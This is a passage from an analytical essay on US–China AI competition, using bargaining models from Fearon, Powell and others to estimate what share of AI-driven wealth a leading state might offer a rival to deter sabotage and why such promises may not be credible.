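American think tanks have suggested more modest bargains that could begin immediately. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers with different access to American AI chips, and using the chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. These deals would win over third states without offering China anything.

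### What the leader could share

The value of these offers depends on what the leader hands over. The 2025 GovAI report, by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, distinguishes three options: sharing the financial proceeds of AI, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the resources used to develop them, such as chips, data and expertise. Justen adds security guarantees and a say in important decisions. The options differ in how much the leader would give up and how easily it could take them back.

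| What the leader shares | What it costs the leader | How easily the leader can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Tax revenue or company profits, which the recipient can spend as it likes | It can stop future payments but can't easily recover past ones. |
| Access to models over the internet | Computing power and some risk of misuse | It can close accounts at once. |
| Models that others can download | Control over how people use and modify them, and perhaps part of its technical lead | It can't recall the copies. |
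| Cloud computing | Scarce chips that its own developers could have used | It can cut off access at once. |
| Chips shipped abroad | The same scarce chips, and a risk that the recipient trains competing models | It would have difficulty recovering them, though future chips might include remote controls. |
| Training methods and expertise | Part of its technical lead | It can't make others forget what they have learned. |
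| Security guarantees | Military freedom of action, and possibly a duty to defend the recipient | It can break a promise, but the recipient keeps any defensive technology it has received. |

The benefits that are easiest to withdraw suit the leader best. Justen suggests that the United States could offer models one to three generations behind its best, limit their speed, or monitor how recipients use them. It would then keep its advantage and could punish a breach immediately. O'Keefe similarly warns against benefits that let a state keep chips or model weights after breaking the agreement. But the recipient also runs the risk that the leader will break it. If the recipient's hospitals and factories run on a service that the United States can switch off, the United States has a new means of pressure.

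A shipment of chips would help China much more than it would help most countries, and would reduce the United States' lead by more. GovAI points out that one AI resource is worth little without the others, so a country that lacks engineers or reliable electricity gains little from more chips. China has both. According to Aschenbrenner, it built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

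Money helps a rival's AI programme less directly, but it could be hard to raise. GovAI notes that in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave more foreign aid than the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income. A yearly payment to China of 5 percent of American output would be about seven times that target, and it would go to a competitor. Much faster growth might make voters more generous, though they would probably want to spend the money on other things.

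AI companies could also adopt the Windfall Clause, a proposal GovAI discusses, under which they would commit to giving away part of their profits if these ever passed a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of world output. This promise costs companies little while they are far below the threshold, but they may later abandon it. OpenAI, for example, originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this model to attract investors. An international fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. This resembles Bostrom's idea of giving rivals shares in those companies.

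The leader would give up very little by sharing some security benefits. GovAI gives the example of American data on objects in space, which the United States shares even with China to prevent satellite collisions. AI systems that detect new pandemics or block cyberattacks might also protect both countries. But some defensive technologies are riskier. Justen warns that better missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence.

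GovAI suggests that an extremely dominant leader share with competitors in a restricted and conditional way, to reassure them that their fundamental economic and security interests will survive. It expects this to face more political and security obstacles than sharing with other states. Critics would probably say that the leader was rewarding an adversary. Patell and Guest answer a similar objection to American restraint in AI by saying that the restraint is meant to benefit the United States. The same reasoning applies to payments. If giving up 5 percent of output prevents a war that would cost more, the leader is better off paying, even if the recipient is an adversary.

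### Does the strategy provoke the race it is meant to win?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente would defeat its own purpose. If the West scales up quickly to gain a decisive lead, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively as soon as either built AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. If he is right, winning would produce no wealth to share, so a promise to share it would be worthless.

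Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI" (AI that people can control) that met the standards. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give quantitative guarantees of its safety. The United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press the rest of the world to follow.

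Tegmark claims that the United States and China would both become much richer this way than either could by dominating the other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so taking everyone else's share would only quadruple its own. If tool AI made the world economy ten times larger and every country kept its present share, both countries would be ten times richer. But tool AI may not bring that much growth if it leaves weak links in the economy.

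Aschenbrenner doubts that the two powers could agree to hold back. A government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. Each side would be tempted to break the agreement in secret and would fear that the other already was. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating, but cheating on a ban on superintelligence could bring such an advantage.

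A large lead, however, would give the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader could pause for six months partway through an intelligence explosion, or use much of its computing power to make its systems safe. This answers Tegmark only if the strategy produces a large lead. Aschenbrenner agrees that with a lead of two months, the United States would probably race ahead without restraint. If the entente makes China try harder, it could shrink the lead that its safety depends on.

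Export controls are supposed to prevent that. Amodei argues that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. China might then be unable to keep up, however hard it raced.

Much of the disagreement concerns which disaster is more likely. One reader of Tegmark's essay commented that people who worry most about permanent authoritarian rule will judge the race differently from those who worry most about losing control of AI. According to Corr, Amodei in 2023 put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Someone who accepts that estimate but thinks a permanent dictatorship is much more likely might still want the democracies to race. Tegmark considers loss of control the default outcome, so he thinks a Western victory would offer no protection.

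An offer to share might slow the race. GovAI argues that a state has less reason to take risks if it expects a good outcome even if it comes second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theory paper, supports this indirectly. It examines when a state would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. The most important factor is how harmful the state thinks a loss of control would be, but a smaller advantage for the winner also makes agreement easier. A believable promise to share would reduce that advantage.

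An offer made after the race can't have this effect unless the rival hears about it beforehand and believes it. The type of benefit matters too. GovAI cites models of competition in which sharing AI technology makes a race more likely, because a lagging state that has almost caught up thinks it can win. Consumer goods or a modest income would do less to help that state catch up.

Amodei has moved closer to Tegmark on domestic regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he calls for mandatory independent testing of frontier models in the United States, patterned on aviation safety, with the government able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, including loss of control. The two still differ on the burden of proof. Tegmark would forbid AGI until its developers showed it was safe, and would regulate its development as well as its release. Amodei would let companies release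 a model unless testing found unacceptable risks, though he accepts that stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon.

Some developers have also become more open to slowing down together, which Aschenbrenner dismissed as "fanciful" in the form of a safety treaty. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reported in 2026 that OpenAI and another AI company had called for coordination on the pace of development. Neither company formally paused its own work. The think tank doubted that other important groups would take up the idea until the US or Chinese government treated it as at least a possibility.

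### Would sharing leave poorer states dependent?

Another objection concerns the risks to the countries that the leader hopes to win over. GovAI warns that a poorer state could come to rely on foreign AI for its public services and economic growth, and that the supplier could then threaten to cut it off unless it adopted certain policies. The leader could also restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then demand concessions for access that the recipient could otherwise have bought on the market.

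Even well-meant conditions can do harm. A safety rule that stops recipients from building competing models also keeps them dependent on the supplier. GovAI compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the world safer but created a lasting inequality that non-nuclear states increasingly resent. It adds that a state seeking influence over poorer countries may welcome an effect that people who want self-determination for those countries consider bad. The entente asks its members for political support, and members that depend on its AI would find it hard to withdraw that support.

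One remedy is to share the means of developing AI as well as finished systems. With computing power, data and training, local developers could build systems for their own languages, farms and hospitals. GovAI recognises that leading states may resist this, especially when AI matters most to their security. It therefore recommends starting with less risky measures, such as better internet infrastructure, which about a third of the world's people still need. Fibre-optic cables would remain useful even if the AI supplier later withdrew.

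Poorer countries could also have more influence over the terms. O'Keefe would involve them in drafting the agreement from the beginning. At present, they have little say in AI agreements. GovAI reports that 118 countries belong to none of seven major agreements and declarations on AI outside the United Nations, while the members of the G7 group of rich democracies belong to all seven.

Competition between suppliers gives poorer states some protection for now. Many AI models are cheap or free to download, and O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace may have to compete with Chinese technological aid with fewer conditions. A country that can choose between American and Chinese systems can refuse the worst terms from either. It would lose much of that freedom if China agreed to stop competing as part of a deal.

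## How large a share a rival would need, and what money cannot buy

Whether China would agree to stop competing depends on what it would get from a deal and what it could get by refusing. An income of 5 percent of American output may be more than enough or far too little. Political scientists who study war have a simple method for calculating the smallest share a state should accept, and with one change the method also applies to a bargain over AI.

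### Why some division should beat fighting

War destroys things both sides value. If two states can foresee roughly how a war between them would end, both should prefer to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995) modeled this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

Two states, A and B, want to divide something with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever wins. On average, war is worth:

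to A: p − c_A

to B: 1 − p − c_B

A prefers an agreement to war if it gets more than p − c_A, and B does if A gets less than p + c_B. Fearon calls the divisions between these limits the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the war, so if fighting costs anything, some division is better for both sides than war.

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

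The model measures losses from fighting relative to the prize. The same number of deaths therefore matters less to a state that cares intensely about winning, which narrows the range of splits both sides would accept. The range can also vanish if both sides are too optimistic. If each player is certain of winning the $100, each expects $80 from fighting after paying the $20 cost, and no split gives both of them that much.

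The players could try to correct such mistakes by comparing what they know. But each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe the other. Fearon considers this one of the two main reasons rational states fight. The other is that a state may expect its opponent to break the agreement later.

### When peace makes the total larger

In Fearon's model, peace avoids the losses from fighting but doesn't enlarge the prize. In a bargain over AI, peace would also allow the boom to go ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two countries' combined output reaches 1,000 if the rival acquiesces but only 200 if it sabotages the boom, with 120 going to the leader and 80 to the rival. The 120 and 80 are their fallbacks, meaning what each gets without a deal.

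If both sides care only about their own income, the rival should accept any share above 8 percent, because 80 is 8 percent of 1,000. The leader should be willing to give up as much as 88 percent, since it would still keep 120.

The rival may also care about how its income compares with the leader's. Suppose that each side values the logarithm of its income plus the logarithm of its share of the total. (On a logarithmic scale, every doubling counts equally.) After sabotage, the rival would have 40 percent of what remained, so it accepts a share s of the larger total if

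ln(1,000s) + ln(s) ≥ ln(80) + ln(0.4)

This simplifies to s² ≥ 0.032, so the rival needs about 18 percent. By the same calculation, the leader would give up at most 73 percent. If only shares count, the rival insists on the 40 percent it could have after sabotage, and the leader on its own 60 percent. Only that split is acceptable to both, and neither side gains from a deal.

The table adds a case in which both sides weight shares three times as heavily as income. Its last column shows what happens if peace yields 10,000 instead of 1,000.

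| What both sides value | Least the rival accepts | Most the leader gives | Least the rival accepts if peace yields 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 8% | 88% | 0.8% |
| Income and share equally | 18% | 73% | 6% |
| Share three times as much as income | 27% | 60% | 15% |
| Share only | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Growth lowers the share a rival would need only to the extent that the rival wants income. If the boom is ten times larger, the minimum share falls by nine tenths in the first row and does not change in the last.

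These shares include whatever the rival produces for itself. If it would produce 50 of the 1,000 without help, the leader has to transfer 30 to reach the 8 percent minimum, about 129 to reach 18 percent, and 350 to reach 40 percent.

The range also doesn't determine where the two sides will settle. A leader that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would pay just above the minimum. If the two sides divided the gain from peace equally, each would get 400 on top of its fallback, and the rival would get 48 percent of the total. Any proposal to buy acquiescence cheaply therefore assumes the leader has a stronger negotiating position as well as a stronger economy.

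### Drexler's case for generosity

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that very fast growth would make sharing easy. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he used "Paretotopia" for outcomes in which all parties make very large gains. The name comes from economics, where a Pareto improvement is a change that helps somebody and harms nobody.

Drexler compares a small expansion of resources with a huge one. Suppose two parties each own half of everything. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other loses 70 percent of what it had. But if the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90 percent, the other has 200 times what it had before.

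The greedy party also has less reason to seek more than half after a huge expansion. An equal split would make it 1,000 times richer, and taking 90 percent would make it 1,800 times richer. On a logarithmic scale, the second outcome is only about 9 percent better than the first. If trying to take 90 percent carries more than about an 8 percent risk of a conflict that leaves the party where it started, it should settle for half. If the total grows by only 50 percent, by the same calculation it should try for 90 percent unless the risk exceeds 59 percent.

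Drexler hopes this reasoning could produce policies acceptable to both the American military and the Chinese Communist Party. He argues that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd once everyone expected abundance.

The argument works only if governments consider the whole expansion at once. Drexler acknowledges this in a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, writing that a series of small decisions is not equivalent to one decision about a transformation. Leaders who bargain over each year's growth may never face a choice about thousandfold growth. Each year's choice would be closer to the 50 percent case, in which grabbing more can be worthwhile.

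The argument from diminishing returns is also more convincing for consumption than for military power. A person with a hundred houses gains little from another, but a government whose rival can afford a hundred times as many missiles may badly want more of its own. The 2024 version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* accepts that a desire for power over others would remain a problem. It also maintains that defences could keep one party's greater wealth from threatening another's security.

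In the 2018 talk, Drexler described completely stable defence as technically realistic but not yet credible to policymakers. Until somebody builds such a system, a rival has good reason to care about its share as well as its income.

### Do states care about the gap?

In international relations, a relative gain is a state's gain compared with its rival's. Realists such as Joseph Grieco argue that a state may refuse a profitable agreement if it fears that the other side will profit more. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) criticised theorists who expected international institutions to help self-interested states cooperate, and who mostly assumed that each state tries to maximise its own returns.

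In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but does so much less when there are more than two. Suppose that an agreement earns one state 10 and its partner 12. The first state falls 2 behind its partner, but if there are other states outside the agreement, it also gains 10 on each of them.

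The United States and China are close to the two-state case in AI, because no third country has comparable models. Trade and diplomacy still involve many other countries, so both powers have some reason to value an agreement that puts them ahead of everyone else. But if the leader outgrew the rest of the world, both would care more about the gap between them than about their position relative to third countries.

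Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that much of the debate has been about the wrong question. He draws on Robert Powell, another political scientist, who pointed out in the 1990s that the two camps assumed different preferences. Observing what states do can't settle a debate about assumptions. On Powell's account, how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security. It will care a great deal if its rival could turn extra wealth into a successful attack, and can care less if attack is difficult.

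Miller makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. In his version, each player loses 5 points if both betray and only 1 if both cooperate, so over three rounds mutual cooperation leaves each player 12 points better off. But this reasoning assumes that both players survive to play again, which fails if one can eliminate the other in the first round. A rival that expects an AI lead to become decisive has the same reason to discount future payments.

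Grieco defended the realist position in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He objected that Snidal, through his assumptions, had avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. He found Powell's model more constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states care about relative gains.

If Powell is right, the leader can partly control how much weight a rival puts on its share. In the example, persuading a rival that it is safe enough to care only about income would reduce its minimum share from 18 to 8 percent, saving the leader about 100 out of an output of 1,000. Reliable defences or limits on the leader's own forces could therefore be cheaper than a larger payment. A leader that used its new wealth for a military build-up would increase the share it had to offer.

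### What the rival could get by refusing

The rival's fallback of 80 depends on its ability to wreck the boom. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the great powers already have this ability and will use it if they have to. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because neither would survive the retaliation.

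A state could attack a rival's AI projects in increasingly serious ways. It could begin by spying on them, then use hackers or insiders to quietly degrade the training of a model. Next it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants that data centres need. If those failed, it could fire missiles at the data centres or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think defence would be difficult. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and raise total spending to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hacking would also be somewhat harder to detect, because the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong.

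According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a rival would have two reasons for sabotage. The leading state might lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. Promising the rival a share of the wealth does not reduce the first danger. If the rival sees a one-in-five chance that the leader will lose control and neither side will get anything, the smallest share it would accept rises from 8 to 10 percent. That minimum would rise further if the rival considered its own destruction worse than having no income.

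In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to block the attack. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia and might start a war by mistake.

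The two positions imply very different prices. In the earlier example, sabotage always worked. Suppose instead that it sometimes fails, and that when it fails, the boom continues and the leader gets 990 of the 1,000 while the rival gets 10. The table shows the bargaining range if both sides agree on the odds of success and care only about average income.

| Chance that sabotage works | Least the rival accepts | Most the leader gives |
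|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 88% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 44.5% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 9.7% |

As Fearon's model predicts, diminishing returns to income widen the range of shares both sides would accept when the outcome is uncertain, because each side will give up some income to avoid a gamble. If both sides value the logarithm of their income and sabotage works half the time, the rival would accept as little as 2.8 percent and the leader would give as much as 65.5 percent.

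But the two sides may disagree about the odds, as Hendrycks and Mazarr do. Suppose the rival thinks sabotage has a 90 percent chance of working, while the leader thinks the chance is 5 percent. If they care only about average income, the rival won't accept a share below 7.3 percent, and the leader won't offer more than about 5.4 percent. They can't reach a deal, even though peace would make the total five times as large as successful sabotage would.

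This disagreement would be hard to resolve. If Chinese hackers had hidden access to an American data centre, Beijing couldn't prove it without helping the Americans find and close the gap. Washington would similarly struggle to prove that its defences worked without showing how to get around them. A small demonstration attack might convince the other side, but it could also start the conflict the deal was meant to prevent.

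Mazarr recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to disperse, hide and harden its data centres, and to keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall behind. Under the promise, each country would show restraint in return for the other's restraint, with no payment. Stronger defences would reduce the share a rival could demand. In the table, cutting the chance of successful sabotage from 50 to 10 percent lowers the rival's minimum share from 4.5 to 1.7 percent. But a rival that doubted the promise would have a reason to strike before the leader finished building those defences.

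Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one country absolute dominance. He thinks most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition similarly, as a long contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If so, Beijing may see little need for sabotage or compensation. Hendrycks and colleagues believe superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities at all. A government with that attitude would be close to the last row of the first table, and offering it more income would hardly persuade it to acquiesce.

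### Regime survival and sovereignty

The share a rival government would need also depends on whether the deal threatens its hold on power. Suppose its rulers value the country's income only if they stay in power. They expect a 95 percent chance of doing so if they choose sabotage, but only a 50 percent chance if they accept a deal that opens the country to foreign technology and inspectors. Their minimum share of total output then almost doubles, from 8 to about 15 percent. If the deal cut their chance to 5 percent, they would need 152 percent of total output, so no possible share would be enough.

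Friedman observes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Chinese Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to the security of its rule as well as to economic and military strength. The party also sees AI as a means of managing social stability. Chinese leaders might therefore fully understand the dangers of advanced AI and still prefer a weaker system of their own to a share in a stronger international one.

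Chinese official statements put sovereignty and development alongside cooperation. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* lists the principles of China's July 2025 Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence as support for the Global South, respect for sovereignty, safety and control, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The American plan, published three days earlier, aimed at "global dominance". A payment that left American dominance in place would fit the American plan much better than the Chinese one.

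Chinese scholars have been more specific about what Beijing would refuse. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) appeared after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. It judges that China is willing to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains, but is unlikely to accept American "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access or to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers insecure.

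This is a serious problem for an offer of access to American models or cloud computing, because the leader could cut off that access immediately. China also has a growing alternative in its own chips, which, according to Fudan University, made up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025.

However, governments may exaggerate these objections. A state that says its sovereignty is not for sale may be holding out for a better offer, and a published action plan is written partly for foreign readers. A government's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities than its statements. China's limited purchases of American chips suggest that it will make some sacrifices for self-reliance, but they don't show that it would turn down a share of a vastly larger economy.

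### Status and territory

Wealth can raise everyone's standard of living, but only one country can rank first. Drexler imagines a future in which billionaires remain at the top and build starships, while the poorest people remain at the bottom but have their own spacecraft. This might satisfy people who mostly want to be better off and can tolerate their present rank, but it offers less to a government that hopes to move up.

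Recognition seems to matter in Beijing. In its account of the May summit, Fudan University stresses that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer competitor for the first time. It also notes that Treasury Secretary Bessent justified the talks by saying that the United States was in the lead and wanted to spread "U.S. values" through global AI rules. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement of 19 May used more equal language, describing both countries as major AI powers that needed to work together on developing and governing the technology.

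An offer from a winner to a loser would fit poorly with that description, whatever the sum. China might find the same transfer easier to accept if it were presented as China's share in a joint project, or as its contribution to governing AI. The leader would give up little by using such wording, but more by giving China a real say in joint decisions.

A deal can bring benefits without giving one side all it wanted. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India to respect the existing position on their disputed border. Relations improved, but India still had less territory than it claimed. He treats the better relations as a dividend of the agreement, separate from the division of the land. AI wealth could similarly be a very large dividend of a settlement that still gave one side less than it wanted of something fixed, such as territory or the right to set global rules.

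Fearon is sceptical that some disputes are impossible to divide, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Even two claimants to a throne could in principle have taken turns ruling, though their subjects would have been very unlikely to accept it.

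Nationalism made such trades harder, since leaders who sell territory may face anger at home. But this may not rule out every bargain. Powell (2006) replies to Fearon that even when states can't divide the issue, there are agreements that both would prefer to war. For example, a lottery with the same odds as a war would give each side the same chance of winning without the destruction. But the loser would have to honour the result.

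Taiwan shows how far this reasoning is from practical politics. Beijing claims the island, but Taiwan has its own government, which would be unlikely to let Washington include its people in a payment. Taiwan also matters directly to the AI balance because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Just Security. If the United States conceded control of the island, China could gain the means to demand more in the next negotiation, so the United States might lose far more than the immediate value of the concession.

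### When the division itself is unacceptable

Friedman thinks the main obstacle to a US–Chinese agreement on AI is how the two countries would divide AI's benefits. He criticizes Plan A, a proposal for such an agreement that relies on extensive inspection of AI hardware. Each side could use inspection to check whether the other is complying, but inspection can't give either a reason to want a deal whose terms it finds unacceptable.

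He argues that Washington would be least likely to grant the terms that would attract Beijing: access to advanced algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the technological frontier. If a deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

Fearon's model suggests a reply to Friedman. If both sides agree on the odds of a conflict and place any value on income, the gain from peace should make some division acceptable to both. In the example, this holds even when both give shares three times the weight of income. If Friedman is right, the reason must therefore be something the example leaves out, such as the fear of losing power or control over one's own technology. In that case a larger boom won't necessarily help, because the losses aren't economic.

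China might be more willing to accept cash that came without inspectors, foreign software or political conditions, because this would avoid several of Beijing's objections. But Washington would have no control over what China spent it on.

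## Why a rival might not believe the promise, and what could secure it

Even money without political conditions would have to arrive every year, and a leader that no longer feared its rival would have little reason to keep sending it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and motive to break it. It can arise without bad faith or misunderstanding. In the version Fearon analysed, the two states know each other's strength and aims perfectly, and both would prefer a lasting agreement to war.

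### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

Fearon considers a declining state that bargains with a rising one. The declining state could get good terms today, but once the balance of power has shifted, the rising state will demand more and the declining one will have to give way. Fearing the peace it would have to accept later, the declining state may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even if it doesn't expect the rising state ever to attack it.

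German leaders were in this position in 1914. They accepted a serious risk of a general war partly because they expected Russia's army to keep growing. Russia could have promised not to use its new strength in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to pursue a somewhat bolder policy there, because Austria would have been unable to object. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

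An offer of AI wealth has the same weakness, because most of the wealth comes later but the rival has leverage now. In Sytsma's simulations, economic countermeasures achieve far less once the gap is wide. This timing could lead a rival to reject an otherwise attractive offer, as an example with invented numbers shows.

As in the earlier example, successful sabotage would give the rival 80 a year. Suppose that both sides value a payment due next year at 90 percent of the same payment today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. An income of 80 a year, starting now and continuing forever, is then worth

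80 / (1 − 0.9) = 800

By next year, however, the leader will be dominant. Sabotage will no longer work, and the leader will need to pay the rival only 10 a year. Those later payments are worth 90 today:

0.9 × 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 90

To make acquiescence as good as sabotage for the rival, the leader would have to pay the remaining 710 in the first year. But the boom has barely begun, and the leader's whole output that year is only 250, so the rival chooses sabotage.

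A binding promise of 80 a year would have been enough to prevent sabotage. If the leader's output rises to 1,000 in the second year and stays there, keeping that promise would leave it with income worth 8,450 today. After sabotage it has only 120 a year, worth 1,200 today. The leader therefore loses far more than the rival from being unable to bind itself, which gives it a selfish reason to look for ways to limit its own future freedom.

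Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition for this kind of failure. Let M₁ be what the leader could secure by using its power, and M₂ what the rival could secure by using its own. B is the value of everything there is to divide, now and in the future, and δ is the discount factor. Bargaining fails in year t if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the leader's power grows in a year. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each party has received as much as it could take for itself. Bargaining therefore fails when the leader's power grows too fast for transfers to compensate the rival.

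In the example, the leader's power grows by 7,710, while the surplus is 7,250. The difference of 460 equals the shortfall in the leader's best believable offer. The leader can hand over this year's 250 and make future payments worth 90, a total of 340, but the rival can get 800 by sabotage.

The example assumes the rival is certain that the leader will become dominant. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure, and that moderate reassurance might then be enough. If the leader fails to become dominant, the rival keeps its leverage and its 80 a year. If it will be clear within a year whether the leader has become dominant, the leader's 250 is enough as long as the rival puts the chance of dominance below about 27 percent. Patell and Guest add that a guarantee needn't last forever if the rival expects to catch up eventually.

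*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, puts the chance higher. It estimates that if only one country developed superintelligence, that country would be more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. At 50 percent, the rival in the example would want 395 in the first year, which is more than the leader has.

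### The leader's own fears, and changes of government

The leader also has to trust the rival. China might accept the payments, spend them on missiles, hackers and its own AI, and then demand more. Powell discusses similar disputes over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a concession today leaves the conceding side weaker in the next negotiation.

Concessions that shift power don't always prevent a deal. Powell describes an earlier result by Fearon that if each small concession shifts power only slightly, two rational states will keep bargaining without going to war. Bargaining can fail when one concession shifts power abruptly. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, war is certain only if a single concession changes the probability of victory by at least 25 percentage points. A steady income is therefore safer to give than the weights of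 a leading model, which could close much of the technological gap at once.

The leader could protect itself by paying in small instalments and stopping if the rival rearmed. But payments that Washington could easily stop would worry Beijing.

Even a well-meaning government can't guarantee that its successors will keep the promise. Powell mentions one Congress's inability to bind another as a common source of commitment problems. Patell and Guest add that the same officials may change their aims as they get closer to dominance. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

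In the example, suppose the present government would keep paying even when it no longer had to, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that a new government will permanently cut the payments to 10. The rival would then need about 143 a year instead of 80. The leader could afford this, so an unreliable political system can make a deal much more expensive without making it impossible.

The rival's rulers may also distrust their opponents at home. In another of Powell's models, a faction that expects a victorious war to keep it in power may choose war even though a settlement would make the country richer. The faction can't rely on its opponents to share the gains from peace if they take over.

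### Paying in advance

The simplest remedy is to pay the rival while it can still do harm. A rival that already has the money doesn't need to trust the leader to send it. In the example, this fails because the rival wants 710 from a leader that produces 250. The leader could try to borrow the difference from third countries, but they too would worry that the leader might default once dominant.

A large advance also wouldn't prove that the leader meant well. Patell and Guest consider a leader that may be either restrained or aggressive, and that can pay a cost now to signal restraint. Both kinds want to avoid an attack before they become dominant, but the aggressive kind gains more by surviving until then, so it would be at least as willing to pay. A rival should therefore value an advance for what the money can buy, not as evidence of how the leader will behave later.

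An advance gives the leader more reason to fear that the rival will break the deal. The rival could take the payment and attack anyway, or use it to prepare a better attack. The leader can reduce this risk by spreading the payment over several months, but each month of delay brings the leader closer to the point where it no longer has to pay.

### Factories and power stations in the rival's territory

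The leader could also give the rival productive assets, such as power stations, chip factories or robot factories built in China. Fearon observes that a rising state can have reason to give away some sources of its new strength, because this makes attacking it less attractive. European powers once had a similar practice they called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains.

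Such assets keep producing even if the leader breaks its word. They also help get around the shortage of money in the first year, because they can grow during a boom. Suppose the leader hands over a robot factory that yields 10 a year and can double its output every year by building more robots. After three years, it yields 80. The leader has handed over the factory early, while it is still small enough for the leader to afford. Shares in the leader's own companies could grow in the same way, but those companies' factories would remain where the leader's government could seize them.

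The rival would need to control the assets as well as house them. Chinese engineers would want the designs, the source code and the ability to make spare parts, so that Washington couldn't shut the factory down from a distance.

That would give the leader good reason to hesitate. A factory that makes robots for warehouses might also make military drones, and a self-expanding industry could help China catch up with or overtake the United States. The leader could offer assets with fewer military uses, such as hospitals or housing, but these wouldn't multiply in the same way. Physical possession also wouldn't protect the assets from a leader with overwhelming military power, though the leader would have to attack another country to take them back.

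### Letting the rival keep its leverage

A leader would keep its promise if breaking it remained dangerous. In the example, one extra year of vulnerability is enough to make an otherwise impossible deal possible. If sabotage still works in the second year, the leader can pay 80 in the first year and the remaining 710 in the second, when its output is 1,000. If sabotage works indefinitely, the leader can pay 80 every year.

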